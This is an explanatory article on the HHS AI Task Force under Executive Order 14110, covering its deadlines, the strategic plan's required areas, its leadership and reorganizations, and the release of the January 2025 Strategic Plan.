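# The HHS AI Task Force: Its Creation and Mandate under Executive Order 14110

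## What the order required of HHS, and by when

The HHS AI Task Force was a group of senior officials at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of artificial intelligence (AI), which called for the task force. Its only assignment under the order was to develop a strategic plan for AI in health and human services. HHS released the Strategic Plan on January 10, 2025, and President Donald Trump rescinded the order ten days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2025).

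The order also gave HHS much other AI work with separate deadlines, and reporters often attributed those deadlines to the task force. Working out who had to do what, and by when, requires some brief background on HHS and on the kind of document the order was.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the President that can bind federal departments, but it is not a statute, which only Congress can make. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), its legal force can come from the President's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or from powers that Congress has delegated to the President. An order that rests on neither has no legal effect. A later President can generally revoke an earlier one's orders.

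Biden acknowledged these limits in section 13, the order's closing section. Agencies had to carry out the order within existing law and with whatever money Congress appropriated, and nobody gained a right to enforce it in court. A patient group, for example, could not have sued HHS under the order for missing a deadline. The task force also could not have bound a hospital or a software company by itself, because a binding rule would have had to come from a part of HHS with authority from Congress. Richards notes that courts can set aside an agency's action under an executive order if it conflicts with the governing statute.

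The order created a White House AI Council to coordinate the agencies' work and keep it on time. The President's deputy chief of staff for policy chaired the council, and the Secretary of HHS was a member.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets out eight principles for federal agencies, including safety testing, competition, workers' interests, privacy and cooperation with other countries. Biden mentioned health care under two of them. He named it, along with hiring and housing, as an area where AI had deepened discrimination, and he listed it first among critical fields where mistakes or misuse could hurt people. The order borrows its broad definition of AI from an existing statute. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that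 people have set, which includes both a hospital's sepsis-warning model and a chatbot.

### The department

HHS spent about $1.7 trillion in fiscal year 2023, or 28 percent of all federal outlays, according to *Department of Health and Human Services* (Tollestrup, Lynch and Cornell, 2024). Most of that money goes to Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs.

At the time of the order the department had 12 operating divisions, the agencies that run programs. Four of them matter most here:

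- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices.
- The National Institutes of Health (NIH) conducts and funds medical research.
- The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handles public health.
- The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the insurance programs and has by far the largest budget.

HHS also has staff divisions in the Office of the Secretary that serve the whole department. One was the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which HHS renamed ASTP/ONC in July 2024. This structure has mostly remained in place. The Trump administration's 2026 budget proposed merging several divisions, but Congress funded the existing structure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*.

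By early 2024 several of these bodies had already made AI policy, each in its own area. Greg Singleton, then the HHS Chief AI Officer, gave examples that BenefitsPRO reported. CMS had barred Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that provide Medicare coverage, from using AI to decide coverage in bulk. ONC had written a disclosure rule for certified electronic health records that use algorithms to support clinical decisions. The FDA had cleared almost 700 medical devices that use AI. The department's Office for Civil Rights was studying how a ban on discrimination in health care applied to AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2024) describes such efforts as early and somewhat fragmented. No single division had a broad enough remit to write a plan for all of them, which is a fair argument for a department-wide task force, though the order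 gives no reason for choosing one.

### The task force's two clocks

Section 8(b)(i) of the order contains both of the deadlines that concern the task force, and they run from different starting points.

The order's first deadline gave the Secretary of HHS 90 days to establish the task force. The Secretary had to consult the Secretaries of Defense and Veterans Affairs, whose departments run large health systems, but was solely responsible for establishing it.

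The other deadline applied to the task force, which had to develop a strategic plan "within 365 days of its creation", with policies and frameworks for the responsible use of AI. It also had to identify guidance and resources to promote that use, including in seven listed areas. The date of the order affected this deadline only through the first one, for creating the task force.

Ninety days from October 30, 2023 was January 28, 2024. If the Secretary set up the task force on that last day, its plan was due 365 days later, on January 27, 2025 (not January 28, because 2024 was a leap year). The next presidential inauguration was on January 20, 2025, so the order allowed the plan to come due a week into another President's term.

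The plan's deadline ran from the task force's creation, so creating the task force early made the plan due earlier by the same number of days. A tracker of the order's requirements kept by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI) records December 2023 testimony to a House committee that the task force had already launched. If that is correct, the plan was due no later than December 2024.

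The order also does not specify whether the task force's plan would be made public. Section 8(b)(i) requires the task force to "develop" the plan, while section 7.2(b)(i) requires the Secretary to "publish" a separate plan. Under a strict reading, the task force could have met its obligation with a plan that stayed inside the department.

### What the Secretary owed separately

Section 8(b) lists four more duties, and section 7.2(b) adds a fifth. The order assigns all five to the Secretary of HHS, with deadlines counted from the date of the order.

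| Duty | Section | Who had to act | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish the task force | 8(b)(i) | Secretary of HHS, consulting Defense and Veterans Affairs | January 28, 2024 (90 days from the order) |
| Develop the strategic plan | 8(b)(i) | The task force | 365 days from the task force's creation; January 27, 2025 at the latest if the Secretary met the first deadline |
| Publish a plan on automated systems in public benefits | 7.2(b)(i) | Secretary of HHS | April 27, 2024 (180 days from the order) |
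| Direct HHS components to develop a quality and assurance strategy | 8(b)(ii) | Secretary of HHS | April 27, 2024 (180 days) |
| Consider steps on nondiscrimination law | 8(b)(iii) | Secretary of HHS | April 27, 2024 (180 days) |
| Establish an AI safety program | 8(b)(iv) | Secretary of HHS, consulting Defense and Veterans Affairs | October 29, 2024 (365 days from the order) |
| Develop a strategy for regulating AI in drug development | 8(b)(v) | Secretary of HHS | October 29, 2024 (365 days) |

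The public-benefits plan concerned the automated systems that states and localities use to run benefits and services under HHS. The order suggested that the plan promote, among other things, notice to recipients that such a system is in use, regular checks for unjust denials, and appeals to a human reviewer.

The quality strategy addressed whether AI tools in health and human services work well enough and continue to do so. It had to include an "AI assurance policy" for evaluating how AI health care tools perform, and to cover what the government would need to assess tools before they reach the market and monitor them afterward. The order gave the Secretary 180 days to direct parts of HHS to develop the strategy, but set no date for finishing it. People involved do not seem to have relied on that distinction. Micky Tripathi, who headed ONC and co-chaired the task force, listed the strategy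 among the items HHS was working on for the end of April.

The order required less on nondiscrimination. The Secretary had only to "consider appropriate actions" to help providers that receive federal money understand and follow civil rights law as it relates to AI. Those actions could include technical assistance or guidance, but the Secretary could comply by considering them without providing either.

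The two duties due in October, a safety program and a drug-development strategy, were more demanding. For the safety program, HHS had to work with Patient Safety Organizations, outside bodies that collect and study reports of medical errors. Together they were to set up a common framework for identifying clinical errors that result from AI, write specifications for a central repository of harmful incidents, and use the evidence to develop recommendations for health care providers. In the drug-development strategy, HHS had to set out principles for regulating AI at each phase of development and identify where it would need new rules or new powers from Congress, and what money and staff were available.

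HHS also had work outside this list. The Secretary had to prioritize grants for responsible AI in health care, with no deadline. HHS was also one of nine agencies that sent the Department of Homeland Security an assessment of AI's risks to critical infrastructure.

The White House did not clearly separate the task force's work from the Secretary's. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), a White House fact sheet from January 29, describes a future role for the task force in developing methods to evaluate AI tools and frameworks for AI in drug development. Those assignments look much more like the Secretary's duties under sections 8(b)(ii) and 8(b)(v). The Secretary was free to give the task force this work, and Tripathi's remarks suggest that the same officials were doing much of it. But the Secretary remained legally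 responsible for the work and for meeting its deadlines.

### How press accounts misread the deadlines

The order's seven duties, two starting points and overlapping staff made mistakes likely, and the trade press made several. In the week of the signing, BenefitsPRO's *Biden to HHS* gave the department a year to establish the task force, but the order allowed 90 days for that and a year for the plan. GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Executive Order Directs Health Agencies to Address Safety Concerns* had both periods right but reported that the three Secretaries must create the task force together, when the order required the HHS Secretary only to consult the other two. Healio's *Executive order directs HHS to monitor AI safety in health care* (2023) correctly gave January 28, 2024 as the deadline for forming the task force but assigned the task force the AI safety program, which was the Secretary's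 responsibility.

A more persistent error appeared in spring 2024. HMP Global Learning Network's *Interim Plan on Responsible Use of AI in Health Care* (2024) reported that an "interim strategic plan" was due at the end of April and the full plan in October. The order mentions no interim plan. The story drew on a Washington Post interview in which Tripathi described four pieces of work due in April: the public-benefits plan, the quality strategy, possible steps on nondiscrimination, and a project on screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids, lab-made genetic material that could be misused to build a pathogen. The first three match the Secretary's 180-day duties, and the fourth was a biosecurity task. None was a draft of the task force's plan. BenefitsPRO quoted Tripathi as referring to an "[interim] end-of-April deadline", with brackets that usually mean an editor added the word, and the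 interim deadline may have been mistaken for an interim plan.

The October date is easier to explain. BenefitsPRO, in its report on Singleton's remarks, also had the plan due "this fall", and HMP Global Learning Network quotes Tripathi himself as "looking to October" for the strategic plan, the safety program and the drug-development strategy. The last two were due on October 29, 2024. The order did not set that date for the strategic plan, which would have been due that month only if the task force had been created in October 2023, within a day or two of the signing. Tripathi may have been describing an internal target or speaking loosely about a busy month.

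Other writers read section 8(b)(i) correctly. Healthcare Dive reported that the task force had 12 months from when it started work. Davis (2024), in a regulatory blog post published days after the 90-day mark, counted a year from the task force's establishment and listed the April and October duties separately. Whether HHS met the deadline depends on the starting point. The plan released on January 10, 2025 was more than two months late if the deadline is counted from the order, but 17 days early if it is counted from the last day on which the Secretary could have set up the task force on time.

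## What the strategic plan had to cover

Section 8(b)(i) sets out the task force's whole charge. It required the plan to include "policies and frameworks" on the responsible use of AI, "possibly including regulatory action, as appropriate".

A framework in this sense is a common method that organizations can adopt. One example is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, whose users map, measure and manage the risks of an AI system. HHS's *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health, Human Services* (2025) later drew on this framework.

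The plan had to cover nearly everything HHS does: research and discovery, drug and device safety, the delivery and financing of health care, and public health. The order refers to the "health and human services sector," but its list of fields leaves out human services, such as benefits for older people. The word "including" introduces the list, so the omission did not excuse the task force from covering them.

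### The seven areas

The order then lists seven areas, lettered (A) to (G), for which the task force had to identify guidance and resources. HHS was already working in most of them.

Area (A) is the broadest. It covers two kinds of AI used in both care and payment: predictive AI, which estimates outcomes such as a patient's risk of disease, and generative AI, which produces new text or images. The task force had to take into account "appropriate human oversight" of their output. For example, a CMS rule required Medicare Advantage plans, from January 1, 2024, to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances rather than from an algorithm that ignored them, according to HHS's written testimony to Congress.

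Area (B) covers tools already in use. A model that works in one hospital can fail in another with different patients, and it can get worse as record-keeping or clinicians' habits change. The order called for long-term monitoring, including how tools perform across population groups, and for a way to tell regulators, developers and users about product updates. The FDA was already working on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer sets out in advance how it will modify an AI device. In October 2023, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles for these plans.

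Area (C), on equity, calls for data broken down by population group, representative data for new models, and checks for discrimination in existing ones. The HHS testimony mentions a population health management model that was re-released after racial bias was discovered. Regular checks under (C) would be meant to catch such a problem early. An April 2024 rule went further by requiring some organizations to act to reduce the risk of discrimination when they use AI in clinical decisions, according to United States of Care's *The Federal Regulatory Landscape of AI in Health Care* (2024).

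Area (D) would build safety, privacy and security standards into software development. For example, a company training a model on hospital records with patients' names removed would test during development, when problems are easier to fix, whether anyone could re-identify those patients. The order also mentions cyberattacks that use AI. In an interview for *The AI worries that keep HHS up at night* (Cirruzzo and Leonard, 2024), HHS Deputy Secretary Andrea Palm said the overlap of AI and cyber threats was what kept her up at night.

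Area (E) covers the documentation that would help a clinic decide whether an AI tool suits its own patients. ONC's disclosure rule requires vendors of certified electronic health records to supply what Tripathi, in *Leveraging Agency Expertise to Foster American AI Leadership and Innovation*, called a "nutrition label" for the AI models in their products. The rule could reach widely because 97 percent of hospitals and almost 80 percent of physician offices use certified systems.

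Area (F) covers work with state, local, Tribal and territorial agencies to spread good uses of AI. HHS suggested connecting states that were further along with those that were behind. For instance, a state that had tried automated translation for benefits applicants could share what worked and what went wrong.

The last area, (G), covers uses of AI that make work more efficient and satisfying, including by cutting paperwork. HMP Global Learning Network reported that Tripathi gave the example of software that helps physicians manage their email.

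### What the wording left open

The phrase about regulatory action describes what the plan might contain and doesn't give the task force power to regulate. The task force could propose a rule, but only a division such as the FDA or CMS could issue it. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, made a similar point about the whole order. It was pleased by how closely the order matched its own principles, but noted that the order created no new statutory or regulatory requirements.

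Section 8(b)(i) provided no money either. In spring 2024 the planning relied entirely on existing agencies and budgets, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

The task force also had no specific duty to consult the public. Section 2 of the order only requires all agencies to take outside views into account "as feasible", including those of industry, academia, civil society and labor unions. Section 8, which also covers the task force, sets stronger requirements for some other bodies. An infrastructure research agency at the Department of Transportation had to seek input on AI "through a public consultation process", and the Department of Education had to consult stakeholders "as appropriate" on its AI resources. The paragraph on the HHS task force requires consultation only with the Secretaries of Defense and Veterans Affairs.

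The order also gives no way to judge whether the plan was good enough. The Secretary's separate drug-development strategy had to do four things "at a minimum", but the strategic plan only had to cover its broad subject matter. Section 8(b)(i) does not require targets, a budget estimate or later updates, and it does not make anyone responsible for approving the plan, so one thin paragraph on each of the seven areas would arguably have complied.

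This looseness let HHS fit the plan to what its divisions were already doing and change course as the technology developed. But it also meant that the plan's value would depend mostly on HHS's own choices.

### How HHS described the work in December 2023

Tripathi gave Congress an early account of those choices on December 13, 2023, about six weeks after Biden signed the order. In written testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, HHS listed five priorities for its AI work:

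1. Develop resources and policies for the safe and responsible use of AI.
2. Improve quality and safety through assurance standards, which are agreed ways of checking that a tool works.
3. Use grants and contracts to encourage responsible AI.
4. Educate the public, health care organizations and states about AI.
5. Make more use of AI inside HHS.

This program covered the whole department, and much of it fell outside the task force's charge. The resources and policies most closely resemble the strategic plan. The assurance standards resemble the quality strategy and safety program that the order assigned to the Secretary. The order also gave the Secretary a separate duty on grants. A different section of the order, section 10, covers the government's own use of AI.

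Grants were relevant to the plan because HHS can influence AI through its spending without writing a rule. NIH alone invested at least $200 million in AI research in fiscal year 2023, and HHS planned to launch several AI challenge grants within 12 to 18 months.

In its testimony, HHS promised the strategic plan "within the next year", or by mid-December 2024. That sentence follows the order's wording closely but omits the phrase about regulatory action. However, HHS said later in the testimony that it was reviewing how AI fit into current rules and exploring where it might need new authority from Congress.

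HHS worded other commitments more tentatively. It "aspires" to produce educational material and "envisions" faster grantmaking, both within 12 to 18 months. It gave itself the same period to develop a comprehensive approach to quality assurance, which an AI safety program "could" support. That program was due in October 2024, before even 12 months would have passed.

In his oral testimony, Tripathi said the task force was already looking at eight areas, including health care delivery, human services, and research and development. These did not match the order's seven areas one to one because they were fields of work, while most of the order's areas are concerns, such as equity or privacy, that arise in every field. He described HHS officials as "AI optimists" whose approach to AI in health care should be "don't trust without verifying".

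### Public Citizen's case for binding rules

Public Citizen's *Specific Recommendations Concerning Healthcare and AI*, an April 2024 memo to HHS, goes through the order's health directives one at a time. The consumer advocacy group wanted much firmer commitments than the order required, partly on the grounds that AI had already hurt patients. In a longer report, it pointed to Medicare Advantage plans that used AI to deny medically necessary care.

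Public Citizen's memo first asked the task force, which had no duty to consult, to meet regularly with patient advocates, civil society groups and representatives of marginalized populations, publish updates, and invite written comments. The task force could have done all of this on its own initiative. Healthcare Dive reported that in March 2024 Singleton, the department's Chief AI Officer, was expecting listening sessions and "perhaps some request for comment". The published plan thanks a "broad set of stakeholders" who volunteered their time, but its acknowledgements do not identify them, so they don't show whether patients had the regular role Public Citizen wanted.

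The group's recommendation on human review would have been harder to carry out. It argued that whenever an AI system contributes to a health decision that may affect a patient, the patient and physician should have a right to an understandable explanation, to human review and to an appeal to a human. Area (A) mentions human oversight only as something to take into account. Such oversight could mean that a hospital employee checks a sample of outputs each month, which would not help a patient who wants to contest one decision. An enforceable right for patients would need a basis in law, which the task force could only recommend.

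Public Citizen also wanted the results of safety monitoring to be public, in a form researchers could search and download. It expected the monitoring bodies to need legal access to providers' data, and suggested penalties for providers that did not report on time, from fines to a freeze on Medicare payments or the loss of a provider agreement. To protect privacy, it favored rules letting patients keep their data out of AI databases or have it deleted.

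In its memo, Public Citizen disagreed most sharply with the order's phrase "informal guidelines", which comes from the Secretary's AI safety program, not the task force's charge. It accepted that such guidelines had a role but thought that formal guidance, rules and even new statutes would probably be necessary. It doubted that companies would report fully without penalties, citing Medicare Advantage insurers' repeated failures to give the government complete data.

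### The case for working with existing powers

HHS officials did not answer the memo point by point, but they had already argued for a more flexible approach. Tripathi told the House committee that "we're not starting from scratch", and Singleton made the same argument in March 2024, citing similar examples of existing agency rules. Singleton added that models that keep learning while in use would need new kinds of monitoring and risk management, and he acknowledged that the existing tools were not the answer for what AI should be in ten years, according to Healthcare Dive.

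The pace of rulemaking is another reason for a flexible plan. HHS proposed its rule on discrimination by clinical algorithms in August 2022 and finished it in April 2024, about 20 months later. ONC finalized its disclosure rule only eight months after proposing it, but Tripathi said the office had been working on it since he took the job in January 2021. A task force with 365 days could hardly have completed several rules of that size. But it could have named the rules HHS needed and proposed dates for them, which would have met part of Public Citizen's demand.

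Tripathi described the order's assignments as things HHS could "accomplish today" and said the task force would also identify gaps and how to fill them. In the long run, new authority and resources seemed unavoidable to him, HMP Global Learning Network reported. In October 2024, Palm gave Cirruzzo and Leonard AI products that fall outside the legal definition of a medical device as an example of such a gap. HHS was still working out whether any other part of the department had authority over them. Public Citizen's memo had raised a closely related problem when it asked the task force to pay special attention to consumer tools such as chatbots that make therapeutic claims. The officials and Public Citizen agreed that there were gaps, and differed mainly over how soon HHS should try to close them with binding rules.

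The AMA's position was close to Public Citizen's on some points. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then the AMA's president, said in December 2023 that the order was no substitute for effective regulation, according to Healthcare Finance News. The principles the AMA released the month before call for stronger oversight and audits when insurers use AI to decide claims or coverage, and for keeping human review of individual cases.

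Industry groups worried more about overly demanding rules. Premier (2023), a company that serves hospitals, warned the House committee that intrusive disclosure requirements could force developers to reveal proprietary technology. It preferred standard measures of results, such as accuracy, bias and false positives. These measures are a reasonable way to compare tools, but they would not give an individual patient the explanation or appeal that Public Citizen wanted.

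In February 2026, hospital groups responded to a later HHS request about AI in clinical care. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) urged HHS to use existing policy frameworks and remove regulatory barriers while adopting policies to keep AI safe and effective. The Federation of American Hospitals (2026) wanted any necessary new rules to form a single federal framework that overrides state laws, because it thought differing state rules would limit the use of AI in health care. Under area (F), the task force was to work with state agencies on good uses of AI, but section 8(b)(i) does not address what should happen when states write their own AI rules.

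## Who sat on the task force and who led it

The order names no chair or members for the task force. It leaves those choices to the Secretary of HHS, then Xavier Becerra, and HHS does not appear to have published a charter or membership list. Most of what is publicly known about the group comes from testimony to Congress, officials' remarks to reporters and a few lines in later HHS documents. These sources are consistent about the task force's general structure but omit most of the names.

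### When the task force began

The White House issued its fact sheet on January 29, 2024, the day after the 90-day deadline. The fact sheet listed the task force among agency actions completed "over the past 90 days". The White House also said that agencies had reported finishing every action due by then. This is good evidence that HHS met the deadline, but it relies on the agencies' own reports and gives no exact date.

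Tripathi's testimony suggests an earlier start. On December 13, 2023, he told the House committee in person that the task force was already looking at eight areas. But his written statement for the same hearing (Tripathi, 2023) refers only to "HHS workgroups" and does not mention an HHS task force. Officials may have drafted the statement some time before the hearing, or the working groups may have started before Becerra formally set up the task force above them.

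Becerra most likely created the task force between October 30 and December 13, 2023. In that case, its plan was due by December 12, 2024, and HHS released it at least four weeks late. If the December groups were only a preliminary arrangement, he may have created the task force as late as January 2024, which would mean HHS was on time. Nobody outside the department can confirm the date without a dated charter or memo from Becerra.

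In the fact sheet, the White House also credited the task force with having "coordinated work to publish guiding principles" for addressing racial bias in health care algorithms. Such bias can arise, for example, when a model uses past spending to estimate how sick patients are, because a group that has had less access to care will look healthier than it is. In his written statement, Tripathi noted that the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, an HHS division that studies how to improve care, had already reviewed the research on racial and ethnic bias in algorithms. The task force, at most three months old at the time, could plausibly have coordinated the publication, but it probably did not do most of the underlying research.

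### Agency heads and eight working groups

Singleton, then the Chief AI Officer, gave the fullest account of the membership on March 13, 2024, at a health technology conference in Orlando. He and another HHS source told Healthcare Dive that the task force consisted of senior officials, mostly the heads of CMS, the FDA, ONC, NIH and the CDC. Four of these are operating divisions, but ONC is a staff division (HHS, 2026), so membership was not limited to the agencies that run programs.

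All five bodies work mainly on health. The list does not include the Administration for Children and Families, which runs many of HHS's human services programs, even though it had published a report on the risks and benefits of AI in January 2023. Singleton said "mostly", so the agency's head may have been a member. The order's list of fields also left out human services, and a published roster would have let outside groups check whether the task force did too.

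Below the agency heads were eight working groups:

- biosecurity
- public health
- health care and human services, in a single group
- medical research and discovery
- drugs and devices
- ethics and responsibility
- critical infrastructure
- HHS's own internal operations

The College of American Pathologists' *New HHS Artificial Intelligence Health Care Task Force Begins to Form* lists seven groups because it splits the same list in the wrong places, which creates a group called "biosecurity public".

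The working groups covered more topics than the strategic plan required. Section 8(b)(i) does not mention biosecurity, and the government's own use of AI, which would fall to the internal operations group, comes under section 10. HHS's assessment of AI risks to critical infrastructure was also a separate assignment. Becerra seems to have used the task force to organize most of the department's work under the order, which helps explain why reporters attributed so many of the Secretary's deadlines to the task force.

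Questions moved upward. A working group would raise an issue and suggest an answer, and the senior leaders, who met monthly, would tell it how to proceed. For instance, the drugs and devices group might have found that nobody at HHS clearly had authority over a certain kind of health chatbot. It could have brought the leaders a proposal to assign the problem to one division or to ask Congress for new powers. (HHS has not released minutes, so this example is hypothetical.)

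A monthly schedule would have given the leaders only about a dozen meetings before the plan came out, enough to settle disputes and approve a direction but not to write a document of nearly 200 pages. The acknowledgements in HHS's *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2025) give some idea of who did the writing. In them, the department thanks the task force, a steering committee, the working groups' co-leads and the writers for work "above and beyond expectations". It separately thanks a Project Management Office for its "leadership, coordination, and direction", which suggests that the office did more than manage schedules and drafts.

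The acknowledgements name no individuals and do not explain how the steering committee related to the monthly meetings of agency heads. The committee may have been a smaller group that made decisions between meetings, or a group of deputies who prepared them.

The plan's chapters follow the working groups fairly closely. The groups on research, medical products, public health, critical infrastructure and internal operations each have one chapter, and the group on health care and human services has two. Biosecurity and ethics have none. The co-leads of the other six groups therefore probably had considerable influence over what HHS published, and their names would be among the most useful to know.

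### Tripathi and an unnamed co-chair

Tripathi is the only task force leader whom public sources identify. He had come to ONC after more than 20 years in the health technology industry. In his December 2023 statement, he gave his ONC post, National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, as his only formal title and said Becerra had asked him to help coordinate the department's AI work, including its work under the order.

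By spring or summer 2024, Tripathi was publicly known as a co-chair of the task force. *A conversation about the HHS plan on AI in health care*, in The Washington Post's newsletter The Health 202, introduced him that way. When an HHS spokesperson confirmed to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, that Tripathi would be acting Chief AI Officer, the spokesperson said he "already serves as co-chair" of the task force.

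None of these accounts names another co-chair, though the title "co-chair" implies there was at least one. That person could have been an agency head or someone from the Secretary's office. Knowing who it was would show whether one of the big operating divisions, such as the FDA, shared in leading the task force or whether leadership stayed close to Becerra and his deputy.

The exact date of Tripathi's appointment as acting Chief AI Officer is also unclear. It fell between March 13, 2024, when Singleton still held the post, and July 8, when Tripathi cited it as his own in an email. The copy of the December 2023 testimony that HHS (2023) keeps on its website could easily mislead researchers, because it lists Tripathi as acting Chief AI Officer and Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy, titles he did not hold at the time of the hearing. The original in the congressional record gives only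 the title he had that day.

Palm, the Deputy Secretary, was the most senior official with a visible and continuing role in the AI work. She chaired a separate AI Governance Board and signed the letter that opens the Strategic Plan. The letter presents the plan on behalf of the whole department and does not give her a title on the task force. She may have sat on the task force's steering committee or received its drafts for approval, and either would have been normal for the department's second-ranking official, but HHS has not said whether she did.

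### Why Tripathi left the Coalition for Health AI

Tripathi's two AI jobs soon conflicted with a third position, at the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a private group formed in 2021 to develop guidelines for safe and responsible AI in health care. In mid-2024, CHAI had more than 2,500 member organizations, including hospitals and technology companies, according to Healthcare Dive. When CHAI named its board in March 2024, it included Tripathi and Troy Tazbaz, director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, as non-voting federal liaisons.

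Both men had left the board by early July. Tripathi told Fierce Healthcare that his roles as Chief AI Officer and co-chair had him "formally working across all agencies of the department", which could create conflicts of interest. He said his decision was no reflection on CHAI or its work. The FDA said Tazbaz left because the agency no longer needed to be involved with the group at that level.

The FDA also faced political pressure. On June 18, Republican lawmakers had written to object to its involvement with CHAI, whose members included Google and Microsoft. They asked about the group's planned assurance labs, which would test AI tools, and warned the agency against outsourcing its responsibilities to an organization that did not guarantee small businesses a place in its governance. CHAI co-founder Michael Pencina replied that large technology companies had only one of the board's seven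 votes and that the group had hundreds of start-ups as members.

The letter was about the FDA, so it relates more directly to Tazbaz than to Tripathi. It came less than three weeks before the departures were public and may have influenced both, but neither official statement mentions it. Wicklund (2024), in *HHS Reorganizes ONC to Highlight AI, Cybersecurity Governance*, took the departures and the reorganization that followed as a sign that the government might be distancing itself from industry.

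Tripathi's explanation is convincing even without the letter. In December 2023 he had told Congress that HHS would evaluate whether it needed an assurance lab project to test algorithms, and CHAI wanted to set up similar labs. If he had stayed on CHAI's board, he would have been advising a group with an obvious interest in HHS's decision while leading the task force that was helping HHS make it. A non-voting seat would have reduced that problem but not removed it. It is harder to explain why he accepted the seat in March, when HHS was already working on assurance. His statement suggests that the difference was the formal, department-wide authority he had gained since then.

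### The July 2024 reorganization

Later that month, Becerra gave Tripathi's office a larger role. HHS renamed ONC the Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy/ONC (ASTP/ONC), and Tripathi became its head. The office took over the department's policy and strategy on technology, data and AI, along with the posts of Chief AI Officer and Chief Data Officer, according to Nextgov/FCW's *HHS reorg seeks to streamline tech, cyber policy* (2024). HHS also revived the post of Chief Technology Officer and placed it there.

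The Assistant Secretary for Administration, who handles internal matters, had previously been responsible for AI policy. Wicklund quotes Tripathi as writing that ONC had long played "an informal role" in technology and data policy across HHS and that the change made this role formal. The Chief AI Officer's duties included setting AI policy for the department, managing the risks of its own AI systems and coordinating its approach to AI in health and human services. The last duty is hard to distinguish from the task force's own assignment.

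In Washington Technology's interview *Inside the HHS reorganization to prioritize AI and emerging tech*, Tripathi was asked whom he reported to and said, "I guess I report to myself." The Chief AI Officer formally reported to the Chief Technology Officer, who reported to Tripathi, but HHS was still recruiting a Chief Technology Officer and Tripathi was filling the Chief AI Officer post himself.

He also said that only three people at the department level had been working on AI before the move. ONC had about 180 staff, so the reorganization put AI policy in a much larger office, though most of those people already had other work. Tripathi said the operating divisions had "most of the real horsepower" and saw his office's job as finding gaps and overlaps among them. If two agencies were heading toward the same project, his office should bring them together. Since only three people worked on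 AI at the department level in the task force's first months, staff whom the divisions could spare must have done much of the work on the plan.

The new arrangement lasted less than two years. On March 31, 2026, HHS moved the Chief AI Officer back under the Chief Information Officer and restored ONC's old name, but left ONC to lead coordination on AI in clinical care. Federal News Network's *HHS CIO regains authority in latest reorganization* (2026) quotes an anonymous HHS source who called the 2024 design "dumb" because it mixed internal operations with an office that deals with the health care sector. In 2024, some former officials had thought the design made sense.

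The critics had a point about internal systems, since ONC's experience was in setting standards for outside companies and hospitals. But that experience was an advantage for the strategic plan, because the plan was mostly about AI in the wider health sector and ONC had just finished a disclosure rule for AI in electronic health records.

### How the task force differed from the AI Governance Board

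By mid-2024 HHS had three bodies with department-wide responsibility for AI, and their names are easy to mix up.

| Body | Origin | Leaders in mid-2024 | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task force | Section 8(b)(i) of the order | Tripathi and at least one unnamed co-chair | The strategic plan for AI in health and human services |
| AI Governance Board | A White House budget office memo of March 28, 2024 | Palm as chair, Tripathi as co-chair | Senior oversight of HHS's own use of AI |
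| Office of the Chief AI Officer | Older than the memo, which gave it new duties | Tripathi, in an acting capacity | Day-to-day policy, inventories and compliance for HHS's own AI |

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wrote the memo to govern federal agencies' own use of AI. HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) describes the department's response. The board first met in May 2024 and planned to meet again in late fall, so it met far less often than the task force's leaders did.

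The Office of the Chief AI Officer required every operating and staff division to name a senior AI liaison, began reviewing AI policies across the department and collected an inventory of the AI systems in use. It also had to enforce a deadline of December 1, 2024, for divisions to apply minimum safeguards to any AI that could affect people's safety or rights, or stop using it until they complied. The office could waive particular safeguards.

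If CMS wanted its own staff to use an AI tool to help review benefit claims, the Chief AI Officer's staff would check whether the tool met the safeguards, and the board could take up any larger policy question. If a private hospital bought a similar tool, neither body would have authority over it. The task force's plan could only recommend how the hospital should test and monitor the tool. In this respect, the Chief AI Officer had more direct power within HHS than the task force had anywhere.

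The bodies' work overlapped despite this division of labor. The task force had a working group on internal operations, and HHS wrote that the Chief AI Officer's staff had carried out the requirements of both the order and the memo "in connection with" the task force. Tripathi held a leading position in all three. The board and the task force probably shared other members too, since both drew on senior leaders from the operating and staff divisions.

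## What was delivered, and what happened after the order was rescinded

HHS released the Strategic Plan on January 10, 2025, which met the order's 365-day limit only if Becerra created the task force on or after January 11, 2024. Tripathi's testimony on December 13, 2023 suggests the task force already existed by then, which would make the plan at least four weeks late, or 23 days late if he testified on December 19, the date Stanford HAI gives. However, the order required the task force only to develop the plan within the limit, not to release it, so a finished draft in mid-December 2024 would have been enough.

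The White House does not seem to have expected the plan sooner. On October 30, 2024, it announced that agencies had completed "on schedule" every action the order required in its first year. Its *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) lists several pieces of work by HHS but not the Strategic Plan. Stanford HAI's tracker gives the plan's deadline as October 29, 2024, apparently counted from the date of the order.

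In its tracker, Stanford HAI wrote in February 2024 that Tripathi and Syed Mohiuddin led the task force, citing press reports and its own contacts with HHS. It later noted that Erin Szulman had replaced Mohiuddin. The co-chair whom press accounts did not name was therefore probably Mohiuddin and then Szulman.

### What the plan contains

The full version of HHS's *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) runs to about 200 pages, and HHS also wrote a shorter overview for general readers. It has a chapter for each of seven domains. Five are primary domains:

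- medical research and discovery
- the development, safety and effectiveness of medical products
- health care delivery
- human services delivery
- public health

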